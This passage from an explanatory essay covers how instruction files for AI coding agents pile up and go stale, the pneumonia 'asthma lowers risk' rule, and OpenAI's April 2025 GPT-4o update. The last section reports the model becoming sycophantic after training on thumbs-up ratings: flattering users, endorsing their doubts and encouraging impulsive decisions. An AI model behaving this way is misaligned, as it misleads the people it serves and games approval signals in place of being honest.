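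Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a rule. It costs almost nothing to add one, but nobody can safely delete it without knowing what it prevents. He models the chance that someone deletes an instruction at age a, counted in saved changes, as

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a), with ρ(a) = e^(−0.222a)

Here ρ(a) is the chance that anyone can still recover the reason for the instruction, and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is no longer needed. The chance of recovering the reason halves about every three changes and falls to 11% after ten. In this model, about three quarters of instructions are never removed.

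The evidence for forgetting is indirect, because repositories don't record what their maintainers remember. If rules mainly went out of date, older ones should be more likely to disappear, but they were less likely to. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which makes sense if they were more likely to remember the reasons for them. Only 0.9% of instructions came with a recorded reason. Files with at least one recorded reason were rewritten a third less often, though teams that write down their reasons may also be more careful in other ways.

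Chakrabarti then tested the explanation by having a language model maintain a list of instructions over 51 rounds, guided only by vague reports of failures. Without notes, the list ended up 211% longer than it needed to be. When the model could attach a note to each instruction describing the failure behind it, the excess was 1.4%. Both lists satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements, so in this test the notes kept the list short but did not make it work better. Notes did improve results in a small test on real repositories. Agents satisfied 44.2% of the instructions tested when a model pruned the files using reconstructed notes, compared with 37.6% when it pruned without notes and 37.5% after the repositories' own rewrites.

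Such a note would also show the person approving a rule how much evidence supports it. Chakrabarti adds that a person should stay involved in deletions, and that automatic pruning should leave safety rules alone. Removing a rule changes future behaviour as much as adding one, so it needs approval too.

A length limit doesn't by itself stop rules from accumulating. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) follows one developer's rules for 41 days. The main file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks, and the developer then capped its size. The file shrank, but the rules moved into other files, and the total reached 17,366 words, 3.5 times its starting size. The developer cut the total by a third by hand, but it immediately began to grow again. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, growth did level off. The number of rules rose from 5 to 18 in three weeks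 and none were added in the fourth, but that record covers only 11 working sessions.

Outdated rules can do damage. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* describes a rule that told agents to store amounts of money as decimal fractions, which computers round imprecisely. The project's code had since switched to whole cents, but the agents still followed the rule. People may also overestimate what their rules achieve. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites an experiment in which automatically generated instruction files did not improve agents' success rate, and files written by people improved it only slightly.

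### The asthma rule

The best-known case of a person catching a bad learned rule comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced written rules, including that asthma lowers the risk of death.

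The rule fit the data because pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to send them home would have taken away the care that was saving them. Testing the rule on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed it. Doctors could reject it because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that these patients had been treated in intensive care.

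Neural networks trained on the same data predicted deaths more accurately than the rules did. The networks could have learned the same pattern, but nobody could read them to check. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way to find out what else might be wrong, so they decided against using the networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the data and found similar patterns, including a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain.

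The asthma case is good evidence that writing a pattern down can expose an error that accuracy scores hide, but weak evidence of how often that happens. The asthma rule contradicted something every doctor knows, so it was much easier to doubt than a rule about large refunds. People also retell the story because the doctors caught the mistake, and nobody counted the plausible but wrong rules that the same doctors may have read and accepted.

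### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on user feedback nobody had turned into rules. The update made the chatbot noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that the training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this signal had weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

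Users may give a thumbs-up because an answer is correct or because it agrees with them, and a model trained on these ratings learns to produce whatever gets a thumbs-up. OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec. A written rule therefore offers little protection if the company also trains the model on feedback that rewards sycophancy and nobody checks that feedback against the rule.

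Inferring candidate rules from the ratings might have helped. A reviewer using the Model Spec would surely have rejected the rule "prefer the answer that agrees with the user". But the same ratings might have led to "prefer the warmer and more encouraging answer", which sounds harmless and could easily have passed review.

Before the update's release, people reviewed the model's behaviour rather than a rule. The standard test results looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later said that it would treat such problems as grounds to block a launch and would require someone to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each one.

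The incident doesn't show how much of the damage the ratings caused. The update combined several changes, including some to the chatbot's memory and to the age of its data, and OpenAI suspected that the changes caused the problem in combination. The company also didn't train a second version on the same ratings after a reviewer had removed the bad rules, a comparison that would show whether ratification could have prevented the problem.
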